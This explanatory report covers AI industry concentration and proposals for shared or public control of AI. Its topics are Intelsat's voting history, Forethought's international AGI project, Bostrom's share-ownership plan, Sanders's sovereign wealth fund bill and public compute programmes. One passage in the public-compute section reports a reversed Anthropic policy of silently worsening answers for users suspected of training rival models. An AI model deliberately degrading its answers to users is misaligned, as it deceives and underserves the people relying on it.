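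Some companies seem to depend more on new investment than others. Anthropic's 2025 revenue covered less than half of its spending. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues put its revenue at an annual rate of over $65 billion, or about $16 billion a quarter. Epoch estimates that its compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic may now be able to survive without new investors as long as customers keep paying, but smaller developers and new cloud companies may not be able to. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to become profitable and that "there will be consolidation."

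A bust could also help new competitors if bankrupt companies' chips were sold cheaply. The sales would probably help less than they did with railways, because track can last for decades and AI chips become outdated within a few years. The companies with the most cash might also buy most of the chips.

A bust is not certain, either. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing three- or fourfold. A shortage of capacity would also favour the owners of data centres, because they could decide which developers to serve first.

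If a crash came, some large companies might ask the government for money. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare to refuse. Refusing would keep public money from protecting dominant firms, but those with their own money could still buy weaker rivals.

There is no good evidence yet that competition in AI can sustain itself. Rivals caught up with GPT-4, and customers got better models at lower prices, but this happened during an extraordinary investment boom. Over the same period, the five largest owners of AI computing power increased their share of the world's total. Nobody yet knows whether the leading developers would stay independent without that investment. A government that wanted them to stay independent would need to decide before a crash who may buy a failing developer, and whether the developer's cloud supplier may do so.

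## Historical precedents for sharing control of a powerful technology

Neither investors nor merger law can guarantee that several AI developers will stay independent. Some proposals therefore call for sharing control of AI through treaties or equity ownership. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI at the proposed scale, so the case for it rests largely on how similar arrangements worked for other technologies.

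A single precedent can prove that an arrangement is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the arrangement would work again, especially if supporters chose the example because it succeeded. An analogy is stronger when historians know why the earlier arrangement worked and the same cause is present in the new case. Failures matter too, and *International AI institutions*, a review of proposed models, lists the Atomic Development Authority alongside successes such as the International Space Station. The United States proposed this authority in 1946 to take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and the authority was never created.

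### Why the United States shared its satellites

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model partly because the United States shared a technology it could have kept. The United States led in communications satellites, although the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. In 1962 Congress passed a law to create Comsat, a private company that would build a global system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable" (COMSAT, 1978). Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement.

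President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and a satellite network that reached poorer countries would help win them over from the Soviet Union. Imposing the network on them would have undermined that goal. The United States also needed some cooperation from other countries, which could refuse to host ground stations and had a vote on which radio frequencies to reserve for space.

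The government also wanted to forestall AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which was planning its own satellite network. AT&T's satellites would have moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations, so the network would probably have served mainly rich countries. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler stations. Intelsat became a shared monopoly in place of the private one that AT&T would probably have held.

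### How shares became votes

The founding treaty dates from August 1964, and the British government published it as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). It gave each member a quota, based on estimates of telephone traffic, that set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The United States had 61.0 percent according to the treaty's annex, although Forethought gives 60.1. Britain had 8.4 percent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, and twelve smaller European members held the rest. The American share of the expected $200 million cost was $122 million.

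The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, as long as members with at least 8.5 more votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's own, for a total of 73.5. If the members could not agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, including the type of satellite for the global network, the margin fell to 8.5 and the total to 69.5.

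Suppose the United States proposed a type of satellite that some Europeans disliked:

| Members in favour | Votes | In the first 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia, Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, France, West Germany | 73.2 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain, France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
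| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The Europeans could delay the choice for two months but could not block it if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the Americans. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations. The United States still needed the support of at least one other member, but the others could not overrule it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

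The treaty also protected the American majority as Intelsat grew. New members could take up to 17 percent of the quotas in total, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6 percent. But at that limit, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only about 7.1 votes together, and the United States would have needed another supporter besides these three.

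### From interim terms to a private company

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger position in later negotiations. The United States wanted to keep the interim terms for as long as it could, and the 1964 treaty helped by leaving them in force until permanent ones replaced them. The treaty set a target of January 1970 for the permanent agreement, which took effect only in February 1973.

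That agreement limited any member to 40 percent of the votes on the board. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held. With 40 percent, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three allies to block a decision under the second rule. Comsat, which had managed the network from the start, lost that role six years later.

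Intelsat's dominance ended because its members found alternatives. The United States banned launches of rival communications satellites from its territory in 1965, but Europe had its own rocket by 1979, and President Reagan allowed competition with Intelsat in 1984. Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules required the same prices in poor ones, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich countries lost interest in supporting it, and the United States did too after the Cold War. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

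### Forethought's design for an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a detailed plan. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but it would be an ordinary member so that China is more likely to join. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen.

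Forethought hopes to get most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions and leaving daily management to the United States. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders would split 15 percent, and countries that followed the project's rules would split 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies could not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI must obey and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

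The founders' separate consent matters because the United States could reach two-thirds of the vote alone. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' consent. If a real treaty did the same, the United States might be able to overrule every ally on the most important questions.

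Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the computing power would be outside the country, every founder could shut down the data centres, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse to give others a way to shut down its data centres, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

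Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice if AI improved itself very quickly and gave the project an overwhelming advantage. Forethought therefore wants the first arrangement to expire, so that people can design a better one later with AI's help. The draft treaty sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought also prefers fixed votes to votes by population, because a country might otherwise gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

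Outsiders would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would agree not to train frontier models without permission. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI. Forethought hopes the benefits would make outsiders less likely to steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

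Forethought tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, but is unsure whether it would be better than well-regulated private development. Like merging the Western projects, it would reduce racing but concentrate power more. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe and partly because AI may improve itself less dramatically than the plan assumed. Both possibilities weaken the case for the project, since its main purpose is to gain time for safety work when progress is fastest.

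### A laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that would be very expensive for any of them to build alone. It publishes its results, and each member state has one vote on its council. An AI laboratory on this model could let researchers from every member country use a large data centre. It would spread access and information widely but produce little income to share. On most questions, a majority of members could overrule any single member, including the country that paid the most.

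Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that majority voting makes decisions easy but deters powerful states, while weighted voting attracts them but disadvantages weaker ones. For example, the United States has not joined the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining and does not use weighted voting. ITER, a fusion project that includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, uses weighted votes but requires unanimity on many matters, including its budget.

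Secrecy is another difficulty for an AI laboratory modeled on CERN. CERN can publish freely because its discoveries have little direct military use, but an AI laboratory that published its model weights would give everyone any dangerous capabilities the models had. If it kept the weights secret, outside researchers would lose much of the benefit. CERN's approach suits safety research better, because members usually gain when other developers adopt a good safety method.

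### Shares in a private developer

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more private companies but letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. This would require less change than creating a treaty organisation, because Alphabet and Meta already trade publicly and company law already protects shareholders. Bostrom would add stronger boards, data centres in several countries and government rules on safety.

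The plan spreads income more reliably than control. In Bostrom's example, anyone can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each, while the founders and other key parties receive class C shares, which carry 1,000 each. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but the design doesn't ensure it. Shareholders would also have no special right to use or inspect the models.

Bostrom argues that even unequal share ownership may be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He measures both by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a state project scores 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake. The argument is reasonable for income, particularly as governments would tax the profits, but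 less convincing for control, because the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth and could buy a large part of the votes.

A government project is not always under democratic control. Bostrom notes that only a few leaders in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

The host government could overrule the shareholders by blocking a product or stopping development. Bostrom wants the government to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. If it broke those promises, other governments could seize the data centres on their territory. The promises would not have prevented the June 2026 order to Anthropic, because a foreign shareholder could have kept the shares and still lost the use of the models.

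### Whether the leading country has a reason to share

A communications network becomes more useful as more countries join it, so the United States needed partners to get the full value of its satellites. But the United States could use AGI at home, or sell access to it, without giving anyone else a vote.

Allies have some leverage because the United States depends on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. That leverage may fade once the United States has enough chips or can make its own. The United States gave up future influence over Intelsat because it expected to lose its lead anyway. A country whose AI was helping to build better AI might expect its lead to grow, so it would have less reason to agree to a deadline for giving up influence.

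Forethought suggests that allies might threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets or even attack data centres. Intelsat offers little evidence that such threats would work, because the United States decided to share before consulting its allies, and European governments soon realised they could not build a rival system. The American government would probably need its own reasons to share AGI, such as cheaper development, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. In June 2026 it cut off allied citizens along with everyone else, so those reasons did not outweigh its security concerns then.

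### A technology that one owner can use against the others

A country that controlled Intelsat could have used the satellites to disrupt its partners' telephone calls, but not to conquer those countries. The members also kept the most dangerous technology out of the arrangement. They could freely use inventions from Intelsat's contracts, except those related to rockets, which can also carry nuclear weapons. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), allowed specialised services only for non-military purposes. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications.

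AI is harder to divide in this way, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an ally's air defences. Forethought hopes that monitoring could keep the shared models out of military use, or that a small group of trusted allies would accept the risk. Its technical safeguards would help, but encryption protects the weights only while they are stored, and the project has to decrypt them to run the model. A government that seized the data centres on its territory might be able to copy the weights before its partners shut the machines down, so the safeguards would need to work within minutes, against the country most able to disable them.

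### Whether a shared project would concentrate power further

*AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government can take it over. Other countries could restrain a state project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment, but an international project that included most of those countries would have fewer outsiders able to stop it. It would be less likely to serve one country's dictator if its members could check each other, but more powerful than a state project if they failed to.

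*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an agency supported by the UN, governments and companies, and lists the centralisation of power among the plan's difficulties. Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal could also concentrate power. In the version with a single company, the government would help that company buy its competitors and might restrict their access to chips. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

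Intelsat was close to a monopoly for over a decade, but competitors eventually gave its customers an alternative. Forethought's project would remove that alternative by stopping its members from training frontier models elsewhere and cutting off countries that tried. Its members would have to rely on the deadline for renegotiation. If the old terms continued until all members agreed on new ones, as they did under the 1964 treaty, the United States could keep its majority by delaying. A stricter treaty could end the project's right to train new models on a fixed date unless the members renewed it. The members would still need a way to enforce that date against a project that might by then be more powerful than any of them.

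## Proposals for the public to own shares in AI companies

Under Bostrom's plan, anyone in the world could buy shares in an AI developer, which would mostly help people who already have money to invest. In 2026, several American politicians and AI companies suggested giving the whole public a stake instead. A government can arrange public stakes in its own country's companies without negotiating a treaty.

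Sanders makes the main moral argument for public ownership in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He says the public should share the wealth from AI because developers trained their models on millions of people's books, songs, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) replies that almost everything people make relies on earlier knowledge, so the same reasoning would justify taking someone's house or car. It adds that people whose work a company copied illegally can sue. Sanders's argument also fits poorly with paying only Americans, since the training data came from all over the world.

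### What the Sanders bill would do

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. This includes chip designers and cloud companies as well as developers such as OpenAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies involved as one of the bill's practical problems.

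Each company would make a one-time payment in new shares, enough to give the fund half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing owner's portion. A company that paid too little would owe 60 percent.

The fund would also receive one share for every share that a company issued later, including shares for employees. If a company worth $1 trillion and half owned by the fund raised $100 billion from new investors, the fund would keep its 50 percent and the existing private owners would drop from 50 to about 41 percent. Without this rule, both would drop to about 45 percent. Private owners would therefore give up about twice as much of the company to raise the same amount, a serious matter for developers that depend on new investment to pay for compute.

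The bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. Google, for example, would have to split its AI work from its search engine, but could keep its chips, data centres and Gemini models together because they all count as AI businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider separating cloud computing from models, which the bill would not do.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and publish its votes every quarter.

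The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no vote on it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* says the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

### Where $1,000 a person would come from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for 342 million people.

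However, a fund worth $7 trillion would need a 50% stake in companies worth a combined $14 trillion. Legis1, a political news service, cites a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI. Half of OpenAI would pay each person about $62 a year. Most of the $1,000 annual payment would have to come from larger companies, particularly those that sell chips and cloud computing.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on things like health care, education and housing. Congress would decide how to divide the money, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

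The fund would also need cash, which shares don't automatically produce. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable. Private shareholders would receive dividends too, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's total annualized revenue was just over $65 billion in August 2026.

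The fund could sell shares instead. Roll Call reports that the bill would forbid this, but the text says only that no payout shall require a sale, so the commission may still be free to sell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the two law professors whose idea the plan is based on, expect the fund to sell shares regularly. They argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that its stake is large enough for it to do so without losing influence. But if the fund sold 5 percent of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50 to 47.5 percent after one year and to about 30 percent after ten. Avi-Yonah (2026) makes the same objection in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, arguing that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the government would have to give up its shares to get an income from them.

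### What half the votes could do

Suppose the fund has 100 million votes and private owners have the other 100 million. A proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. The fund can block anything by voting against it, but it needs at least one private vote to pass a proposal.

Many small shareholders don't vote. If the owners of only 80 million private shares voted, the fund would win an ordinary vote by 100 million to 80 million. It would still need other shareholders' support for a merger, which usually requires a majority of all shares, including those not voted. With exactly half the votes, the fund could therefore reliably block proposals and often, but not always, pass them.

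A veto over shareholder votes would give the fund little direct control over whether a company trains or releases a model, because shareholders don't usually vote on those decisions. Executives make them, and the board can overrule or dismiss the executives. The fund would therefore need directors. Sanders promised it "equal representation" on each board, but the Senate text gives it only as many directors as its shares entitle it to elect. If shareholders voted on each seat separately and the private owners voted together, every election could end in a tie, which would usually leave the sitting directors in office.

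Company directors normally have a duty to their company and its shareholders, but any directors who represented the fund could put the commission's five goals ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

Many technology companies also have founder shares with extra votes. Imagine a company with 100 million ordinary shares, which carry one vote each, and 10 million founder shares, which carry ten. The founders start with half the votes. The table compares two ways of giving the fund half the company's shares:

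| What the fund receives | Fund's votes | Founders' votes | Other owners' votes | Fund's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million ordinary shares | 110 million | 100 million | 100 million | 35% |
| 100 million ordinary and 10 million founder shares | 200 million | 100 million | 100 million | 50% |

If the fund received only ordinary shares, it would own half the company but control little more than a third of the votes. The bill avoids this by requiring each company to give the fund shares of every class in the same proportions as its existing shares. In the example, the founders' share of the votes would then fall from half to a quarter. A government that negotiated a stake with each company would get this protection only if it insisted on it.

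The commission also could not vote in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. This is sensible, since an owner of half of every developer might otherwise turn them into a cartel. But it might also stop the commission from voting for the same safety delay at several companies. In Gan's model of the AI race, a common rule on speed reduced the danger far more than removing a competitor did, so the restriction could rule out one of the most useful things a shared owner might do.

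### Smaller stakes and deals already made

AI companies have proposed milder versions. OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI, and Anthropic suggested national funds with stakes in AI. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had floated the idea that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to the government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Legis1 values 5 percent of OpenAI at $42.6 billion. That is about $125 a person if the government sold it all, or about $6 a year at the 5 percent payout in Sanders's bill.

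President Trump also liked the general idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). He did not say how large a stake he wanted or whether it would carry voting rights. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that a voluntary deal would give the public money but no votes, and they warn that a later administration could cancel it. They also suspect that companies would offer shares in return for lighter regulation.

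The Trump administration's deals with other companies show what such stakes might look like. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and a planned $2 billion in nine quantum-computing companies. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government demanded a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions. Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the government part of their revenue in exchange for permission to export chips, which provides income without requiring the government to own shares.

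| Arrangement | What the public holds | Power it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of each company | Half the votes, plus directors |
| Altman's reported idea | 5% of each company | Not specified |
| Intel | About 10% | No director; the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters |
| US Steel | One golden share | Veto over certain decisions |
| Nvidia and AMD | Part of some revenue | None as an owner |

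The government's stake in Intel is worth about five times what the government paid for it, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). But that gain doesn't show that the public has any more influence over Intel, and the terms of the deal give it very little.

The public also can't easily check what it owns. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) counted 32 deals across four agencies and found no central record of them. Only one of those agencies, which Congress set up to invest in foreign development, had clear legal authority to own shares. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, notes that an executive order can't create one.

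As of July 2026, nobody had published details of a federal stake in a private AI developer. In mid-November, the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) still discussed the idea as a proposal.

### How the oil funds differ

Supporters often cite Norway and Alaska, which have turned oil money into public investments. Norway's fund manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Alaska's has over $89 billion and pays residents an annual dividend.

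Norway's and Alaska's funds show that a government can own shares for decades without taking over the companies. But DeHaven, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders would have the government take shares from private owners.

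Norway has invested its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, so a fall in the oil price does less damage to its savings, whereas Sanders's fund would own only AI companies. If AI reduced wages while making these companies richer, the fund would compensate people when they needed it. But if the AI boom collapsed, the fund would lose value just as workers in the industry were losing their jobs.

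Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have no purchase money at risk because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but losses could still reduce payments that people had come to rely on. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, even though its fund is not tied to a single industry.

### Owning for income and owning for control

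The public could own shares to get a steady income, which doesn't require votes, or to stop dangerous decisions, which doesn't require dividends. The government already gets income without votes from profitable companies through its 21 percent corporate tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that shares are better than the tax because a company can report small profits to the tax authorities while its shares become very valuable. If the aim is to capture that value, non-voting shares would be enough, and the fund could sell some of them to invest elsewhere.

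A golden share could give the government control even more cheaply, by letting it veto a sale or a change in a company's purpose while private investors kept all the profits. Avi-Yonah thinks control is the better reason for public ownership and prefers a golden share, or regulation like that applied to public utilities. A golden share would also last longer than an ordinary stake, because nobody would need to sell it to raise cash.

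A golden share lets its holder block only the decisions listed in its terms. The holder can't use it to make a company spend more on safety or reveal what its models can do. It's also unclear what a golden share would add for a government that can already restrict a model by law. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 without owning any of the company.

Ownership may add more when officials don't yet know what to prohibit. A director can see a company's plans before it acts on them and ask questions that no law requires the company to answer. Such information may be the most valuable thing a public stake could bring, but the public would see only some of it. The bill requires annual reports on what the fund's representatives do, but allows the reports to leave out confidential business information.

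### Whether Congress could take the shares

The Congressional Research Service says that companies or shareholders "may challenge" the constitutionality of Sanders's bill, but doesn't name a specific clause. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, points to the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and argues that calling the transfer a tax would not change what it is. It cites a case in which the Supreme Court found that New York had taken property by making a building's owner accept a cable box on the roof, which involved far less property than half a company.

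Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision is good evidence that a tax need not be paid in cash, but it doesn't settle whether a government may collect half the ownership of a business. Under their proposal, companies would issue new shares, so existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each would be worth half as much. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to taking shares from them.

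The Constitution also requires Congress to divide a "direct tax" among the states by population. Bloomberg Government's *Revival of the Wealth Tax May Prompt Constitutional Challenges* says a tax on wealth would probably count as one. The rule would make a tax on AI shares almost impossible to apply, because a state with few AI investors would have to pay as much per resident as California. Sanders's bill calls its tax an excise, which is a tax on an activity, possibly to avoid this problem. But the size of the tax depends on the ownership of the company, not on how much AI business it does.

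These objections apply less to Trump's approach because the companies agree to it, at least formally. The Volokh Conspiracy still raises legal doubts about it, since a government can use regulation or subsidies to pressure a company into giving up shares.

### A regulator that needs AI profits

If the fund existed and a new safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. The law might still be worth it, but its opponents could tell every voter how much money they would lose.

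Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like the idea of a public fund because it could protect them from regulation and competition, including from China. In his view, giving up a 5 percent stake would be worthwhile for them if it made the government reluctant to restrict its own investments. DeHaven adds that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and can't remain neutral towards companies it partly owns. The chip-export deals already create this conflict of interest, because the government earns money when it permits exports.

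Public ownership could instead make politicians more careful. Avi-Yonah expects voters to blame the government if a company it partly owns does serious harm. He thinks the risk of blame might also put politicians off public ownership altogether.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker accept that the Trump deals lacked public debate but defend public ownership itself. They think the important question is whether people will have any say in how a few companies change work and public life. They note that European and Asian governments often own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and that this helps keep jobs in the country. These examples are useful evidence that public owners can influence companies, but weaker evidence about AI safety. Protecting jobs at a carmaker usually helps its workers and local politicians, whereas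 a government that delays a powerful model may be giving up income and a military advantage.

Critics from different political traditions oppose the idea. Open Markets, which campaigns against monopolies, calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that if the government partly owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and would choose worse than a market would. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This objection is stronger against stakes in a few selected companies than against Sanders's bill, which treats all large AI companies alike. But the bill could also reduce competition, because a company would lose half its shares when its revenue passed $200 million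 and might sell itself to a larger rival instead.

### Who would appoint the owners

The President would nominate all seven commissioners, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists of candidates for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would supply those for the other three. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but the bill only requires the leaders to consult a senior member of the opposition on five of the seats, and they would not need that person's agreement. When Sanders introduced the bill, both leaders belonged to the President's party.

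No more than four of the seven commissioners could come from one party, though four is still a majority. They would serve five-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare this independence with the Federal Reserve's. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of such limits on removing officials, so the protection might not last.

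The Volokh Conspiracy asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want a president they opposed to control the AI industry. Even if no president ever misused the fund, it would concentrate power by holding half the votes at every large American developer. An army that bought AI from three companies to avoid depending on any one of them would still depend on the same shareholder. Several funds with different ways of choosing their managers, perhaps including state pension funds, would spread that power better, but they would find it harder to agree when a company needed to be stopped.

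### How full nationalisation differs

Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and partial stakes or profit-sharing "soft". The difference matters more than his terms suggest. In full nationalisation, the state owns the whole company, chooses its managers and doesn't have to persuade any other owner. Under Sanders's bill, private investors would keep half the profits and half the votes, so they and the fund could each block the other. The government would need only one more vote to gain a majority and end the investors' power to block it.

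Shareholders could do better under nationalisation than under Sanders's fund, which would pay them nothing, if the government bought their company at its market price. Buying half the shares in companies worth $14 trillion in total would cost $7 trillion, which is one reason the bill relies on a tax.

A state that nationalised AI developers could keep several of them and let them compete, though it would be tempted to merge them to save money and chips. Private owners could no longer object, and there would be no separate company to challenge an order in court or refuse a contract. A company that is only half state-owned could still do both.

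## Public compute, public models and decentralised training in practice

A government that doesn't want to own AI companies can build some AI capacity of its own and let people choose between it and private services. Narechania and Sitaraman recommend this public option as a way to discipline private suppliers. It can include public compute (state-funded chips that outsiders may use), public models, or both. By late 2026 several governments had such programmes, but all were far smaller than the companies they were supposed to counterbalance.

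### What a public option is for

When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, a business in Berlin that relied on them had to find another supplier at once. A country with its own data centre could run an open-weight model there, and no foreign company or government could switch it off. The open-weight model would be months behind the best closed models, but the gap hardly matters for many office tasks.

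Researchers need a fallback too. Russell Wald of Stanford says in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* that even the richest universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs, the chips that run most AI, while large companies have hundreds of thousands. Some experiments also can't be done by renting access to a company's model. The non-profit EleutherAI wanted to study how to prevent a model from explaining how to make bioweapons, and it built its own models from scratch because outsiders can't experiment on the internals of a closed one. Companies can also restrict research that threatens them. Konwinski cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers to people who seemed to be using the model to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but users had no say in it beforehand.

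A public service can also help buyers judge private prices. California negotiated a 50 percent discount on Claude for its state agencies in June 2026, but a buyer can't tell whether that is a good price without knowing what the service costs to supply. The state's community colleges have asked for $21 million to build their own AI network, at what their proposal calls a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). That is about $10 for each of roughly two million students. However, the estimate comes from the colleges requesting the money, and nobody can check it until they build the network.

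The other benefit is expertise. A public laboratory that has trained a large model employs people who can judge what is technically possible, while officials who have only ever bought AI must take a supplier's word for it. California's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the state's planned public computing cluster to include staff who can run it as well as the machines.

### The American programmes

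The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024. Through it, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funding agency, matches researchers with computing time, data and models from government centres and private companies. Researchers submit proposals, and reviewers and the providers decide who gets what. The pilot had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026 and had over 25 companies and non-profits as partners, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

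NSF has since awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will run together (UC San Diego, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The money pays for a single application portal, training and coordination, not a large stock of chips. A separate $100 million programme will support an initial ten regional hubs (Bennet, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, 2026). By November the resource had been renamed the National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing (Hoke, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, 2026).

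*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) classes the NAIRR pilot as "outsourced provision" because companies provide much of the computing. The pilot widens access, but companies can stop lending it chips. The government's own supercomputers don't fully solve this problem, since most are not well suited to cutting-edge AI.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, does not yet have chips, users or rules on access. Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, called for a plan for a cloud platform that the public would fully own, based at the University of California if possible. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group that had been working with the responsible agency formed the planning consortium with the agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping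 public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities, and its report is due on January 1, 2027.

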